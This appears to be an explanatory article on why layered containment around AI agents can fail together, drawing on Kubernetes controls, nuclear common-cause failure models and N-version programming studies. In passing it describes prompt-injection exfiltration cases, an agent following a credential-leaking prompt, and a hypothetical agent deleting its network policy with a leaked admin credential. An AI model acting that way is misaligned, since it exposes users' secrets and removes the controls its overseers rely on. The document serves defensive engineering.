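# Common-mode failures in layered containment for AI agents

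## What are the layers around an AI agent, and what does it mean for them to fail together?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also run commands, edit files, install software and call other services, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Organisations that run agents therefore use containment, which limits what an agent can do, whatever it tries to do. Containment usually has several layers, each a control or group of controls meant to stop a harmful action even if the others fail. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

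Layers often share something, such as a configuration file, a password, a piece of software or a staff member, and a fault in the shared part can open several layers at once. In July 2026, for instance, agents being tested at OpenAI reached the public internet through a package server that their isolated environments shared.

AI agents need containment as well as training because models are probabilistic, so training makes harm less likely but does not rule it out. Anthropic's engineering account, *How we contain Claude across products*, splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure, which training lowers, and the damage a failure could do, which grows as developers give agents more access. On a benchmark of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an agent reads, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and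 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

Sometimes a harmful instruction gives the model nothing anomalous to detect because it comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a routine-looking prompt into the company's coding agent. One of the setup steps was to read a file of cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Only a block on the file or on the outgoing traffic would have helped. Human approval is a weak substitute for such blocks, since users accepted roughly 93% of the same product's permission prompts.

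### The four layers

A software company, for example, runs a coding agent on a cluster of cloud machines managed by Kubernetes, the widely used open-source system for running containers. The agent picks up tickets, edits code, runs tests and proposes changes. It runs in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes starts containers. It is allowed to start test workloads in its own project area and reach three outside services: the model, the company's code host and a mirror of public software packages. It is not allowed to touch production. Four layers enforce these limits. The company generates the settings for all four from one repository, one deployment pipeline applies them to the cluster, and one administrator credential can edit them all. These choices are reasonable because a single repository gives reviewers one place to look and a single pipeline keeps the settings consistent.

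The identity layer comes first. When the agent sends a request to the cluster's control interface, the server checks the attached credentials, usually a token, to establish which account is making the request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server rejects a request that fails this check with status code 401. If the server accepts a stolen or copied token, the layer fails without raising an error, and every later check uses the wrong identity. The default settings add to this risk. Red Hat, which sells a Kubernetes platform, pointed out in May 2026 that pods automatically receive an account token, although most agent pods don't need to reach the cluster's interface.

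Next, the permission layer takes the account name as given and checks whether that account may perform this action on this object. If not, it returns a 403 error. The layer fails when a rule grants more access than anyone intended. Nothing then looks wrong, because the log records an authorised call from a known account. A cluster can run several authorisation modules, but a request proceeds if any one of them approves it, so a second module gives requests another way in and doesn't count as an extra barrier.

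In the admission layer, by contrast, one rejection from any module stops the request. This layer handles requests to create, change or delete something, and it can inspect the contents of the object as well as the name of the requester. In the example, it rejects software images without the company's signature and pods that ask to use the host machine's own network. It also includes an action gate, which checks each command the agent proposes before it runs. When the admission layer fails, a workload runs that should have been blocked. Kubernetes does not apply admission control to requests that only read an object, so if the permission layer wrongly lets the agent read a production password through the Kubernetes API, cluster admission cannot stop it.

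The network layer acts when a pod tries to open a connection. Its rules determine which addresses and ports the pod can reach, and block connections to any others. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes several cases in which a cluster has such rules but a pod is still unprotected. All egress, or outbound traffic, is allowed by default until a policy selects the pod. A policy has no effect if the cluster lacks a network plugin that enforces it. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while. In the most common implementation, rules that select pods ignore any pod on its host machine's network, so the network layer depends on the admission layer to reject such pods. The policy interface also cannot log which connections it blocked or accepted, so a team needs another way to check that the layer is working.

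### The multiplication argument

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula for how much protection layers provide. If each layer misses an attack with some probability, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with the product of those probabilities. Suppose each of the coding agent's four layers fails to stop one harmful attempt in 100. All four then fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in 100 million.

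Independence has an exact meaning here. Write M1 to M4 for the events that the first, second, third and fourth layer miss a given harmful attempt. Whatever the layers are like, it is true that

P(all four miss) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × P(M3 | M1, M2) × P(M4 | M1, M2, M3)

where the bar means "given that". The multiplication argument replaces the last three factors with the layers' ordinary miss rates. That is legitimate only if a miss by the earlier layers leaves the later layers' chances unchanged. So among the attempts that have already got past identity, permission and admission, the network layer must still miss only one in 100. Those attempts are a peculiar selection. Many of them may have got that far because of something that also weakens the network layer, and a miss rate measured over all attempts gives no information about that. Nor is it enough that separate teams built the layers,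 or that each team measured its own rate correctly.

If four layers each miss one attempt in 100, their joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if the misses never all coincide, to one in 100, if they always do. The separate rates are not enough to narrow that range. Suppose that on one attempt in 1,000, a faulty template from the pipeline leaves all four layers open. Each layer can still have an overall miss rate of one in 100, but the joint rate is now at least one in 1,000. That is 100,000 times the one in 100 million expected if the layers failed independently, even though the template causes only a tenth of each layer's failures. Reliability engineers call that share the beta factor.

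Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested action gates on 560 actions that they should have blocked. A set of pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and an AI judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%. For two AI judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected rate was 1.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%, nearly five times as high. Nobody adapted attacks to the gates during the test, so even the first pair's result may not hold against an agent that keeps looking for a way through.

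Another mistake is to count layers that could never have stopped the attempt. In July 2026 Red Hat ran the same coding agent in three pods. One had a sandbox that filters outgoing traffic, one ran inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), and one had both. An attempt to send secrets out succeeded in the pod with only the virtual machine, and an exploit of a kernel flaw succeeded in the pod with only the sandbox. The pod with both stopped both attacks, which is a good reason to combine them. But only one of the two controls could stop each attack, so the chance of an attack succeeding can't be estimated by multiplying two miss rates.

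### Four ways through

Engineers call failures dependent when the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. The firm exida explains that, in road-vehicle safety terminology, dependent failures are either common-cause or cascading.

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single event or root cause. For example, an engineer might rename the label that the shared template puts on the coding agent's pod and forget that two other files still use the old label. The network policy then selects no pod, so the default applies and all egress is open. The admission rule admits only pods with the old label, so it rejects the agent's pod every time the cluster tries to start it. This one mistake has broken both layers, but there is no breach because the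 agent is not running.

Now suppose the engineer had instead written the admission rule to require signed images only for pods with the old label. After the renaming, the rule restricts nothing. Both layers fail open, and an unsigned image can start and connect to anywhere. This is a common-mode failure, which is a common-cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If one cause pushes both sensors off by a similar amount, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system detects no fault. For containment, the common-mode failures that matter are those in which the layers all let a harmful action through.

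In a cascading failure, one layer's breakdown causes the next. The coding agent finds the administrator credential in a build log, the identity layer accepts it, and the agent uses it to delete the network policy. The network layer was sound until the identity layer failed, whereas the renamed label affected both layers directly.

In a bypass, a layer works as designed and the attack still gets through. The coding agent needs its code host to work, so the network layer has to allow that destination. A malicious file in a ticket contains hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for the same code host, and the agent uploads the company's source code to the attacker's account. An outside party reported a similar case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where the approved destination was Anthropic's own interface. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated,"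 Anthropic wrote. A team that counts only malfunctions will leave bypasses out of a layer's miss rate, so its estimate of one in 100 will be too low even before it multiplies the layers' rates together.

Industries use these terms differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary lists an unintended cascading effect among the possible common causes, whereas ISO treats cascading effects and common causes separately. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, covers any failures with the same failure mode, even if their causes differ. ISO's narrower usage seems more practical for containment, since a team that finds two open layers needs to know whether one repair will close both.

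### The same question about training

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for making the models themselves safe. If ten methods each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in 10 billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten methods add no protection.

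Dung and Mai then compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods are easy to adopt: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early to feign good behaviour. Dung and Mai attribute this to the methods' shared training pipeline and their shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This shared dependence is much the same problem as the coding agent's single repository.

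Dung and Mai call the comparison exploratory, and its individual entries are judgements open to dispute, but their advice about priorities does not depend on those entries. A method that fails more often can add more protection than a reliable one if it fails in different cases. The same is true of containment layers. If one layer misses one attempt in 100, adding a second that independently misses one in 10 lowers the joint miss rate to one in 1,000. Adding a layer that misses only one in 100 leaves the rate unchanged if it misses exactly the same attempts as the first.

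## How do engineers calculate failures that share a cause?

Nuclear reactors have spare pumps, valves and generators for each safety function so that one can fail without harm, but a single design flaw or maintenance mistake can still disable the whole set. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed calculating the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its spares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later made such calculations routine. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) lists the NRC's main guides: a general framework in 1988, guidance on modelling and data analysis in 1998, and revised rules for classifying events in 2007.

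Idaho National Laboratory keeps the NRC's database of common-cause failures, with records going back to 1980. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists four conditions for an entry. Two or more components must fail or degrade in the same system at the same plant. They must do so close enough together in time that the system might not do its job. A single cause must link them, through something that also exposes the other components in the group. And the fault must lie in the components themselves, not in outside equipment on which they all depend. This last condition excludes failures of shared outside equipment, which are often the problem in containment.

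Engineers split each shared-cause failure into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same cause reached the others. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives the example of a pump that failed because of high humidity. The moisture came from a steam leak and reached the pump's controls because maintenance staff had not sealed the control cabinet properly. If the same crew had followed the same procedure on a second pump in that room, the leak could have stopped both. The procedure and the room would then be the coupling factors.

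The coding agent's renamed label fits the same pattern. The engineer's edit was the root cause, and the coupling factor was the label that both the network rule and the admission rule relied on. More careful review would make such edits rarer. Having the two rules select pods in different ways would not make the edits rarer, but it would stop one edit from opening both layers.

### The beta factor

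Let Qt be the probability that one component fails when needed, for any reason. The beta-factor model splits it into a part that affects only this component, QI, and a part from causes that fail the whole group, QC:

Qt = QI + QC

The beta factor is β = QC / Qt, so QC = βQt and QI = (1 − β)Qt. If any one of m components is enough to keep the system safe, the system fails when a shared cause strikes or when all m components fail separately. Ignoring the very small chance that both happen at once,

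P(all m fail) ≈ βQt + [(1 − β)Qt]^m

In the earlier example of the coding agent's faulty template, Qt = 0.01 and β = 0.1, so the shared term is 0.001. The separate term for four layers is 0.009 to the fourth power, or about 0.0000000066. Nearly all the joint misses therefore come from the template.

| Number of similar layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
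| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

A second layer helps a great deal because it stops most of the first layer's separate failures, but further layers add almost nothing. If the layers failed independently, a fifth layer would cut the joint failure rate by a factor of 100. Here it cuts the rate by less than 0.001%, because m appears only in the separate term, which is already far smaller than the shared term. But halving β would halve the joint failure rate.

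The same numbers change how a team should react to finding one layer open. If failures were independent, the chance that the other three are open too would be one in a million. With β = 0.1, it is one in 10. Under NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the regulator's own analysts, analysts raise the calculated probability of a shared failure when one component fails, and keep the increase even if the other components pass their tests. The regulator wants to know how dangerous the underlying lapse was, including whether it could have affected the components that still worked. A containment team also needs to know, more urgently, whether the other layers are open now, which it can find out by testing them.

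### Causes that reach only some of the components

In the beta-factor model a shared cause fails either one component or all of them. Real causes can fall in between: a bad batch of parts may have gone into two pumps out of three. For three similar components, engineers therefore use three probabilities. Q1 is the probability that a particular component fails alone, Q2 that a particular pair fails from a shared cause, and Q3 that a shared cause fails all three. Each component belongs to two pairs, so its total failure probability is

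Qt = Q1 + 2Q2 + Q3

There are three ways to lose the whole group. All three components can fail separately, one can fail alone while a shared cause takes the other two, or one cause can take all three. The second way has three versions, depending on which component fails alone, so

P(all three fail) ≈ Q1³ + 3Q1Q2 + Q3

The multiple Greek letter model expresses these probabilities through Qt and two fractions. Given that a component has failed, β is the probability that the cause also fails at least one other. Given that a cause has failed at least two components, γ (gamma) is the probability that it fails the third as well. Then

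Q1 = (1 − β)Qt

Q2 = ½β(1 − γ)Qt

Q3 = βγQt

Suppose Qt = 0.01, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Then Q1 is 0.009, Q2 is 0.00025 and Q3 is 0.0005, and all three components fail together with a probability of about 0.00051. The beta-factor model is equivalent to setting γ to 1 and gives 0.001, so including γ corrects an overestimate by a factor of two in this example. Larger groups need another letter for each additional component, to account for the chance that a shared cause also reaches it.

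### Counting failure events

The Greek-letter fractions are difficult to estimate directly from records. NRC instead uses the alpha-factor model, whose parameters come from counting events. Let m be the number of components in the group, and let nk be the number of recorded failure events in which exactly k of them failed. Then

αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm)

So αk is the fraction of failure events that involved exactly k components, and the alphas add up to 1. If a group of three has had 100 failure events, of which 97 involved one component, two involved a pair and one involved all three, the alphas are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. For three components tested at different times,

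Q1 = α1Qt

Q2 = ½α2Qt

Q3 = α3Qt

With Qt = 0.01, the group fails with a probability of about 0.0001. The event counts give only the alphas, so analysts have to estimate Qt, how often a single component fails, separately. They can convert the alphas into Greek letters for plant operators who prefer that form. For three components tested at different times, β = α2 + α3 and γ = α3 / (α2 + α3).

The timing of tests changes how many chances engineers have to detect a shared failure. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, counts these chances for components A, B and C. If staff test all three at once, one round gives each pair one chance to reveal a shared failure. If they stagger the tests, a shared failure of A and B can show up when they test A and again when they test B, so each pair gets two chances and the trio gets three. With staggered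 tests, the same number of observed double failures therefore gives a lower estimate of the probability of double failure.

The general formulas are

staggered tests: Qk = αkQt / C(m − 1, k − 1)

simultaneous tests: Qk = kαkQt / [αt × C(m − 1, k − 1)]

where αt = α1 + 2α2 + … + mαm, and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose a component's k − 1 partners from the m − 1 others. For a pair, the second formula gives almost twice as high a probability of double failure from the same alphas. Records often do not show which schedule the staff followed. Degonish found that the raw data for a pair of diesel generators that fail to start give an α2 of 0.0068 if the tests were simultaneous, and an equivalent of 0.0034 if they were staggered.

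Staggering tests also exposes shared faults sooner. Suppose three components are each tested every three months. A fault that has disabled all of them can stay hidden for up to three months if the tests coincide, but for only one month if they are evenly spaced. When one component fails its test, staff must check the others straight away, as the operating rules for US reactors require when a diesel generator fails. The same routine would work for containment layers, where a failed check on one layer should trigger checks on the rest.

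### A bound that needs no independence

One limit on joint failure holds whatever the layers share. Every attempt that all four layers miss is also an attempt that the network layer misses, so joint misses cannot be more common than network-layer misses. The same is true for each of the other layers. Therefore

P(all four miss) ≤ the smallest of P(M1), P(M2), P(M3) and P(M4)

If four layers miss one attempt in 20, one in 50, one in 100 and one in 1,000, at most one attempt in 1,000 gets past all four. Without evidence on how the misses overlap, a team can claim no more protection than its best layer provides. For layers with equal miss rates, this worst case is the beta-factor model with β = 1.

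Partial evidence can tighten the bound. Suppose each of four layers misses one attempt in 100, and a team has good reason to believe that the network layer's misses are independent of the others', but doesn't know how much the misses of the identity, permission and admission layers overlap. At most one attempt in 100 gets past all three of those layers. The team can multiply that by the network layer's miss rate, so at most one attempt in 10,000 gets past all four. This bound is 10,000 times higher than the estimate that treats all four layers as independent, but the team can defend it. It still depends on accurate miss rates for the individual layers, measured on the kind of attempts they will face.

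### What the reactor records contain

Emergency diesel generators power a reactor's safety equipment when outside power is lost. For 2006 to 2020, Ma and Kvarfordt report about 153 independent failures to start and one common-cause failure. Degonish lists the common-cause failure, which disabled both generators of a pair in 2009. The recorded cause is an inadequate procedure.

One event is too few to support an estimate. The laboratory therefore starts with data on all component types from 1997 to 2015, weighted as about 23 events, of which 0.47 are double failures. It then adds the diesel records. The total is 1.47 double failures in about 177 events, so α2 for a pair is 0.0083. For a group of three generators, α1 is 0.9927, α2 is 0.0047 and α3 is 0.0027. The diesel data contain no triple failure to start. Analysts adapted the 2009 event to a larger group by counting it as half a double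 failure and half a triple one.

These estimates are very uncertain. For four generators, α4 has a mean of 0.0012, but its 90% range runs from 0.000004 to 0.0047, a factor of more than 1,000. Even so, shared-cause failures are too large a contribution to leave out. If each generator fails to start with a probability of 0.0022, the value Degonish uses, the probability that three independent generators all fail is about 11 in a billion. With the alphas above, it is about six in a million, or roughly 550 times higher.

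Diesel generators have a small beta, below 0.01 for a failure to start, so the 0.1 in the coding-agent example is only an illustration. Travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, are far more strongly coupled because debris from a storm can reach all of them at once. For screens blocked by extreme environmental conditions, α2 for a pair is 0.153, about 18 times the diesel value.

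Across all equipment from 1997 to 2020, design was the most common cause of common-cause failures, followed by human error. Design was also the most common coupling factor, ahead of maintenance and environment. Among complete failures, in which every component in the group fully failed at the same time, environment, human error and design were about equally common causes. Counts like these show where to look for shared causes, but Ma and Kvarfordt warn against using them to compare the strength of coupling, because the alphas give less weight to partial failures.

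### Estimates for separate causes

An alpha factor averages over all causes of failure. When a maintenance mistake causes a pump to fail, plant operators object to the NRC judging the event with a number that also reflects storms and design flaws. O'Connor and Mosleh proposed a cause-based version of the model in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, and Idaho National Laboratory has since estimated alpha factors for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other.

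Engineers do the same count within each group. If nk,i is the number of events in which cause i failed exactly k components, and nt,i is the number of all failure events from cause i, then αk,i = nk,i / nt,i. Weighting each αk,i by that cause's share of all failure events and adding the results gives the ordinary αk. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives values for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. For a pair of pumps, the ordinary α2 is 0.0107, compared with 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. A failure event with an environmental cause is therefore about three times as likely as the average failure event to involve both pumps.

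Wishart and two co-authors, who work for the power industry's research institute and the reactor maker Westinghouse, doubt that the records can support such detail. The database allows only one cause per event, although the humid pump had at least two. Causes and coupling factors do not match one to one, and analysts have sometimes coded the same failure differently in different records. Many of the estimates are also too uncertain. An error factor is roughly how many times higher or lower than the middle estimate the true value might plausibly be. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, which Wishart and colleagues would treat as undetermined, and 5% have one above 10,000.

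In its December 2025 handbook, the regulator, NRC, also generally advises against cause-specific alphas and allows them only for checking how sensitive a result is. It prefers estimates that start from the history of the same kind of component, such as pumps or valves, instead of from all equipment pooled together. That seems the better choice for now, because we learn little about any of five causes by dividing one diesel event among them.

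### Why a borrowed beta suits containment badly

In their usual form, all these models assume that the components are similar enough to have the same failure probability, Qt. The coding agent's layers check a token, look up a rule, inspect a software image and filter a connection. These tasks are so different that there is no reason to expect the layers to share a Qt.

For reactors, NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* generally puts components that are different enough to need separate failure data into separate groups, with no term for failures shared between the groups. The NRC accepts that this can understate the risk, since different machines may still have the same maintenance staff or surroundings. In 1998, a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump at one plant both failed through their packing, the material that seals the shaft.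 Their different drives did not protect them from a fault in a part they both had. Containment layers that differ in function but take their settings from one repository are similarly exposed to a fault in that repository.

Engineers also need a record of past failures to use these models. US reactors have decades of detailed reporting, but the number of common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect this to make estimation harder. No comparable public database appears to exist for the layers around AI agents, and a team that borrowed a reactor figure would have no good basis for choosing between the diesel figure of 0.008 and the screen figure of 0.153.

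Betas can be inaccurate even when applied across neighbouring reactors. Some NRC models used the ordinary alphas for similar equipment in two reactors on the same site. But when the NRC reviewed 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in more than one reactor. It now tells analysts to multiply the shared-failure parameters by 0.1 in such cases until better estimates are available. Since even neighbouring reactors need a tenfold correction, applying parameters from diesel generators to access rules could require a correction of almost any size.

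NRC notes that the beta-factor model can be useful when data are scarce or a simple approach is enough. Even a rough β can show, for instance, how few shared failures it takes to make the independent estimate too low. With four layers that each miss one attempt in 100, the term for shared failures, βQt, is larger than the term for separate failures once β exceeds about Qt³, or one in a million. No team could plausibly show that fewer than one in a million of a layer's failures has a shared cause, so the independent estimate is unsafe for these layers whatever the true value of β.

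To get an actual number, it is better to give the shared component its own event in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to the combinations of events that cause it. In its handbook, the NRC recommends this for a power supply that serves all of a reactor's relief valves if the supply's failure is under study, even though a general common-cause term for the valves might cover that failure indirectly. Ma and colleagues take the same approach to a digital control system whose failure disables equipment in several other systems. They distinguish this from the failure of redundant copies of the control system, which the ordinary models were designed to handle. A deployment pipeline that sets the rules for four containment layers closely resembles that digital control system.

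Wishart and colleagues argue for modeling storm failures as consequences of the storm, not as random failures that happen to coincide. Failures caused by extreme environmental stress have an α2 of 0.219, roughly ten times the average. A faulty configuration release resembles a storm more than ordinary wear.

For the coding agent, let T be the event that a faulty template has opened all four layers, and let r1 to r4 be the probabilities that each layer misses an attempt for reasons of its own. Then

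P(all four miss) ≈ P(T) + r1 × r2 × r3 × r4

If P(T) is 0.001 and each r is 0.009, the result is again about one in 1,000. But the layers can now have different miss rates, and the company can estimate P(T) from its own records. For example, if a faulty template was live on one of the past 1,000 days, 0.001 is a reasonable first guess, though one such day is weak evidence.

The company can also calculate the effect of separating one existing layer from the others. Suppose it moves the network rules to their own repository and pipeline, with a different administrator, and the network layer still misses one attempt in 100. A faulty template now opens only the other three layers, so the attempt succeeds only if the network layer independently misses it. That happens in 0.001 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 100,000, which is a hundredfold improvement. Adding a fifth similar layer gave an improvement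 of less than 0.001%. A borrowed beta could not show this difference, because it contains no information about what the layers share.

Analysts can model a shared cause as an explicit event only if they have thought of it. Reactor analysts keep a general common-cause term for whatever they have not modelled separately, and a containment team could do the same with a range of values. Suppose that between 1% and 10% of each layer's remaining failures in the original four-layer design have some other shared cause. That would add between 0.00009 and 0.0009 to the joint miss rate of 0.001. At the upper end, unidentified causes would contribute almost as much to the miss rate as the template does.

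## Why do separately built checks miss the same cases?

Containment layers may miss the same attempts even if a company gives each layer its own repository, pipeline and administrator, so that no single faulty template can open two of them. This is because some attempts are hard to catch for anyone who builds a check. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people write separate versions of the same program.

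In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately from one specification, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method's best-known advocate was Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong about the same input, so the majority will be right far more often than a single version. By the mid-1980s, Swedish State Railways was running two different programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Comparing the programs this way doesn't protect against a mistake that both of them make.

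### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether some radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

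Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two of those cases, eight versions failed together. Contact between classmates does not explain this, because the shared faults appeared in versions from both universities.

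Some of the faults were simple. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them and checking whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. As a result, one version failed on 231 cases and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. Four programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. This shared mistake made versions fail together on only eight cases, because it affected each program differently.

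About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch most one-off slips, so the remaining faults tend to come from misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing makes each version more reliable but leaves behind the faults most likely to coincide.

### The dispute

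Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the result. They called the student programmers' work a "casual programming process", thought 200 acceptance tests too few, and argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, programmers wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

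In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that their critics should have counted failures on the same input, because a voting system compares outputs. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, as happened in their experiment. They found no test of independence in the UCLA group's papers. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did test independence and rejected it, as Knight and Leveson's experiment had. That study used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics was on its team.

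The reply is partisan and presents its opponents' case only in extracts. Still, Knight and Leveson had data on the narrow question of whether failures were independent, while their critics had only a conjecture. Nobody had shown whether a stricter process would make joint failures rarer. Knight and Leveson concluded that, for this one application, reliability estimates based on independence were too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

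Aircraft makers also disagreed about whether to run differently designed programs side by side. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus did so in its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps guard against mistakes in the requirements. The review found no reports of catastrophic failures caused by software design faults in systems that use different programs side by side, but it also found too little data to tell whether spending the same money elsewhere would have improved safety more.

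### The experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers used 23 models, each inside one of five agent products, and asked every model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening cases. The researchers ran those 48 programs on a million random cases, using the original specification and definition of failure.

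More than half of the programs, 27, never failed. But on 429 cases at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of those 115 come from one program that failed 10,469 times, often enough to coincide with many other failures by chance. This program makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. Among the 13 Pascal programs, which do not include it, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

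Programs often failed on the same cases even when they were written in different languages or built with different agent products. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. That was true of 81 of the 146 such pairs written in different languages, and of 87 of the 158 built with different agent products.

The main cause was that many agents computed the wrong circle. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program must find the smallest circle that contains them, but these agents computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger, so the program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. A program with this mistake failed on roughly 420 of the million cases, so 200 random screening cases would expose it only about 8% of the time.

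Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and their analysis finds an ambiguity in two of the conditions that involve angles. But the circle mistake is an error of geometry, and clearer wording might not have prevented it. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, did not think any of their students' common faults came from ambiguity.

Voting among the agents' programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three using a majority vote failed 131 times. Much of the gain came from outvoting the worst program. When two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, the group chose the wrong answer, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. A containment stack needs only one layer, rather than a majority, to catch an attempt, but this doesn't help when every layer shares the same mistake.

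The experiment covers one small program, and each set-up produced only one version, so a second run would give different counts. Its result still agrees with the 1986 result, even though the programmers were very different.

### Why hard cases produce joint failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed how separately built programs can fail on the same inputs even when their builders have only the task in common. The model applies equally to checks on an agent's actions.

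Imagine all the checks that competent teams might build for one job. For each case x, let θ(x) (theta) be the fraction of those checks that would miss it. This is the difficulty of the case. A company now picks two of the checks at random. Each one misses x with probability θ(x). Picking one has no influence on picking the other, so both miss x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Writing E for the average over all the cases that arise in use,

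P(one check misses) = E[θ]

P(both miss) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the checks' average failure rates gives the squared mean. On average, separately built checks fail together more often than this predicts, unless every case is equally hard. The difference is the variance in difficulty across cases.

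Suppose that 10% of harmful actions are hard to detect, and that each of two checks misses a hard action with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and never misses the rest. Each check then misses 0.1 × 0.1 of all harmful actions, or one in 100. If their misses were independent across all harmful actions, both checks would miss one in 10,000. They actually both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is ten times as many, because all their misses fall among the hard actions. The difference between the two rates, 0.0009, is the variance of the miss probability across harmful actions.

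When one check misses a harmful action, that is evidence that the action is hard to detect. The other check misses one in 100 harmful actions overall, but one in 10 of those the first check missed. This happens even though the two checks share no template or password.

With four such checks, one harmful action in 100,000 gets past all four, but multiplying their individual miss rates gives one in 100 million. Each extra check still cuts the joint miss rate tenfold, because it has a 90% chance of stopping even a hard action, whereas extra layers in the beta-factor example soon added almost nothing. If one harmful action in 1,000 could get past every check that anyone might build, no number of extra checks would bring the joint miss rate below one in 1,000.

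Improving the checks can make it less accurate to estimate their joint miss rate by multiplying their individual rates. Suppose improvements leave only 1% of harmful actions hard to catch, and each check still misses a tenth of those. A single check then misses one harmful action in 1,000, and both checks miss the same one in 10,000. Multiplying their miss rates gives one in a million. The pair is ten times safer than before, but the estimate is too low by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Eckhardt and Lee note that a low rate of coincident errors does not imply independence.

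They also worked through an example of majority voting among programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 cases. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Under the spread of difficulty they chose, it takes 17. That number is an illustration, because they had no measurements of difficulty and picked a spread they thought reasonable.

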